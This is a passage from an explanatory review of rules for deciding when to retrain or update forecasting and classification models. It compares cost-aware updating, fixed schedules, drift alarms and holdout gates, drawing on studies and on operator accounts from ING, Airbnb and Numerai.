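| Months 1 and 3 | 10, 11, 10, 11 | €4,200 | €1,000 | €5,200 |

Updating immediately costs €500 and saves €800 in errors, so it is better than never updating. Waiting one month is cheaper still, because the single update then falls nearer the middle of the period. Under the rule, the old model would therefore stay in use in month 1. If an update cost only €200, the cheapest schedule would be to update in months 1 and 3, at €4,600, and the rule would lead to an immediate update.

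Regol and colleagues tested the method on seven classification datasets, two of them synthetic. The tasks included predicting whether a flight would be late and identifying animals in photographs. Their method had the lowest total cost, averaged over a range of update costs, on every dataset except the flight data, where another cost-aware method was slightly better.

On an electricity dataset, where the task was to predict whether the price would rise or fall, the method updated more often when updates cost less. When the cost was high, the best schedule in hindsight had no updates, and the method averaged 0.1. When the cost was low, the best schedule had 5.6 updates and reached 83% accuracy, while the method made 2.5 and reached 75%. Methods that update whenever they detect a shift made about one update in both cases because they ignore cost.

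Nobody has shown that the rule works for forecasting. Unlike classification error, which lies between 0 and 1, forecast error can grow without limit after a break, although Regol and colleagues say other probability distributions could handle this. The regression can also learn only from the kinds of shift in its record, which covered about eight past models in the main experiments.

The method describes a model by its last training date, but an incrementally fine-tuned model also depends on every earlier round of fine-tuning. A record of models updated monthly may therefore give poor predictions for a model that skipped two rounds.

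### Fixed dates, alarms and gates

Most users choose between simpler rules. They can update on fixed dates, when an alarm detects a change, or only when the new model beats the old one on recent data that neither has trained on. Here, "gate" means the last kind of rule.

Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, compared all three on 47,982 monthly series using exponential smoothing models. Katz re-estimated the numerical parameters every month in every case, and an update meant choosing again whether the model should include a trend or a seasonal pattern. Such an update changes the model more than one round of fine-tuning does and takes little compute, but the comparison of rules is still informative.

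Choosing the model's form on fixed dates worked well enough to leave little room for a more sophisticated rule to improve on it. Over 36 monthly rounds with a three-month horizon, choosing the form every four months was as accurate as choosing it every month and took 28% of the computing time. Choosing it every eight months raised the error by 0.06%, and never changing it raised the error by 0.87%.

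The alarm was a tracking signal, a method from the 1960s. It compares a running average of the model's signed errors with a running average of their sizes:

$$E_t=0.2\,e_t+0.8\,E_{t-1},\qquad M_t=0.2\,|e_t|+0.8\,M_{t-1},\qquad \text{signal}=\frac{E_t}{M_t}$$

The signal is near 0 if the errors cancel out, and 1 or −1 if they all have the same sign. It triggers an update when it passes a limit such as 0.6. This rule did slightly better than a fixed eight-month schedule but updated more often, and it did no better than a four-month schedule with the same number of updates. Katz attributes this to the start of each count, when any three errors of the same sign trigger an update. Even a good model has a one-in-four chance of producing three such errors in a row.

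The gate held out the latest 12 of 36 months, fitted every candidate form to the other 24, and switched if the best candidate beat the current form by a wide margin. Three-month-ahead forecasts made after a switch were worse than those from the fixed schedule (scaled error 0.714 against 0.687). Katz points out that the gate chose and scored the candidate on the same 12 months, which made the candidate's advantage look bigger than it was. At horizons of six months or more, the gate did better on average than the eight-month schedule.

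Katz removed the weakness at short horizons by using the gate only to decide whether to update, then choosing the new form with a standard criterion on all 36 months. This version beat the eight-month schedule at every horizon, although only by 0.0010 in scaled error at three months and 0.0017 at eighteen. Someone fine-tuning a network could apply the same idea by using held-out data to decide on an update, then training the accepted update on the whole segment.

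*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) reports a related simulation in which retraining at a cost-based threshold clearly beat retraining on well-tuned fixed dates. The threshold did not consistently beat CUSUM, an old detection method that adds up deviations and triggers when the total passes a limit.

An alarm can also save a lot of retraining. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, tested one at the Dutch bank ING, which forecasts its servers' processor and memory use two weeks ahead. The bank retrained its models every month. The alarm instead compared statistical features of the latest two weeks, such as variance and autocorrelation, with those of an eight-week reference period. Over about nine months and 16 series, it cut retrainings by 50% to 67%. The error was lower on seven series, higher on eight and unchanged on one,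 and it differed by less than 7% on all but one series.

The exception was a machine's memory use, which had short, sudden changes and where the error rose by 19%. After each alarm, the detector had to collect a new reference period before it could raise another, and it missed large changes meanwhile. The first retraining also came so soon after the change that its data included little of the new pattern. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues recommend monthly retraining for series like this one and retraining after alarms for the rest.

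In Katz's controlled experiments, fully refitting the model at every period worked best after an abrupt, lasting shift, outperforming even a quick alarm. After outliers or a short burst, the rules that rarely updated worked best because they left the model unchanged. The next table lists the main risks of each rule.

| Rule | After a lasting break | After a temporary one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | The model stays out of date until the next update | An update may happen to fall during the disturbance |
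| Alarm | The update comes early but has few new data to learn from | The disturbance itself sets off an update |
| Gate | Held-out data from before the break can block a good update | Held-out data from the disturbance can let a bad update through |

Suppose roadworks outside the ice cream kiosk cut its sales from 100 a day to 40 from day 571 onwards. The user trains on days 501 to 580 and holds out days 581 to 600. The old model forecasts 100 and the updated one 90, so their squared errors on each held-out day are 3,600 and 2,500, and the update passes the gate. If the road reopens on day 601, the updated model's forecasts will be 10 too low every day. If the road stays closed, the update was in the right direction but too small.

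The sales data up to day 600 are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only those data can tell them apart. A sign at the roadworks with the reopening date would show which case applies. The example ignores the possibility that a pretrained model might pick up the drop, and later the recovery, from its context without any update.

### What operators report

*How we knew COVID was over* (Katz) describes how Airbnb's forecasting team now regularly chooses between refitting a model on newer data, respecifying it (changing its structure) and leaving it alone. The team leaves the model alone if its errors are within the range expected under the model. If the errors lean persistently in one direction and get worse, the team respecifies the model. Otherwise it refits.

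The rule is based partly on past mistakes. A large event once pushed up bookings in one market for a quarter, and the team refitted early. The next two forecasts were too high, and the model recovered only when the event dropped out of its training data. In another case, the model had learned an unusual pattern in when customers cancelled during the pandemic. The pattern ended, but the assumption remained through a series of routine refits until somebody investigated why the forecasts kept missing in the same direction.

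Respecifying had its clearest success during the recovery from COVID. Airbnb's model for smaller destinations borrowed information from markets that had behaved similarly in the past, but those markets were now recovering at different speeds. After refitting, the error was about three times its pre-pandemic level. The team changed the model so that each market borrowed from its neighbours and from places with a similar recovery, and the error on held-out data from the recovery period fell by a little over half. Katz gives no absolute errors, and the account's charts use synthetic or illustrative data, so outsiders cannot check the size of the gains.

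For a pretrained model, holding means skipping an update round and refitting means running one. Respecifying has no exact equivalent, but the closest options are probably to lengthen the context, add an input such as a holiday calendar, or discard the accumulated updates and start again from the pretrained weights. Starting again may matter more than it does at Airbnb, because an unusual quarter eventually drops out of a training window, but its effects can persist through incremental updates.

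*When to Retrain a Model*, a forum post by a participant in Numerai, a tournament for predicting stock returns, gives a longer comparison of updating a model with leaving it alone. The participant retrained one model every week from January 2025 and kept a frozen copy of each of the first dozen weekly versions. The frozen copies did as well as the retrained model for about five months, and then the retrained model did better. Later the frozen copies did better for a while, before they stopped earning positive returns.

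The participant concludes that weekly retraining is probably unnecessary and that monthly retraining is the minimum. No version was retrained monthly, so the test supports the first conclusion better than the second. The participant also tested only one model. The frozen copies were highly correlated, so a dozen of them provide little more evidence than one. Their final decline coincided with a new version of Numerai's dataset, which only the retrained model switched to.
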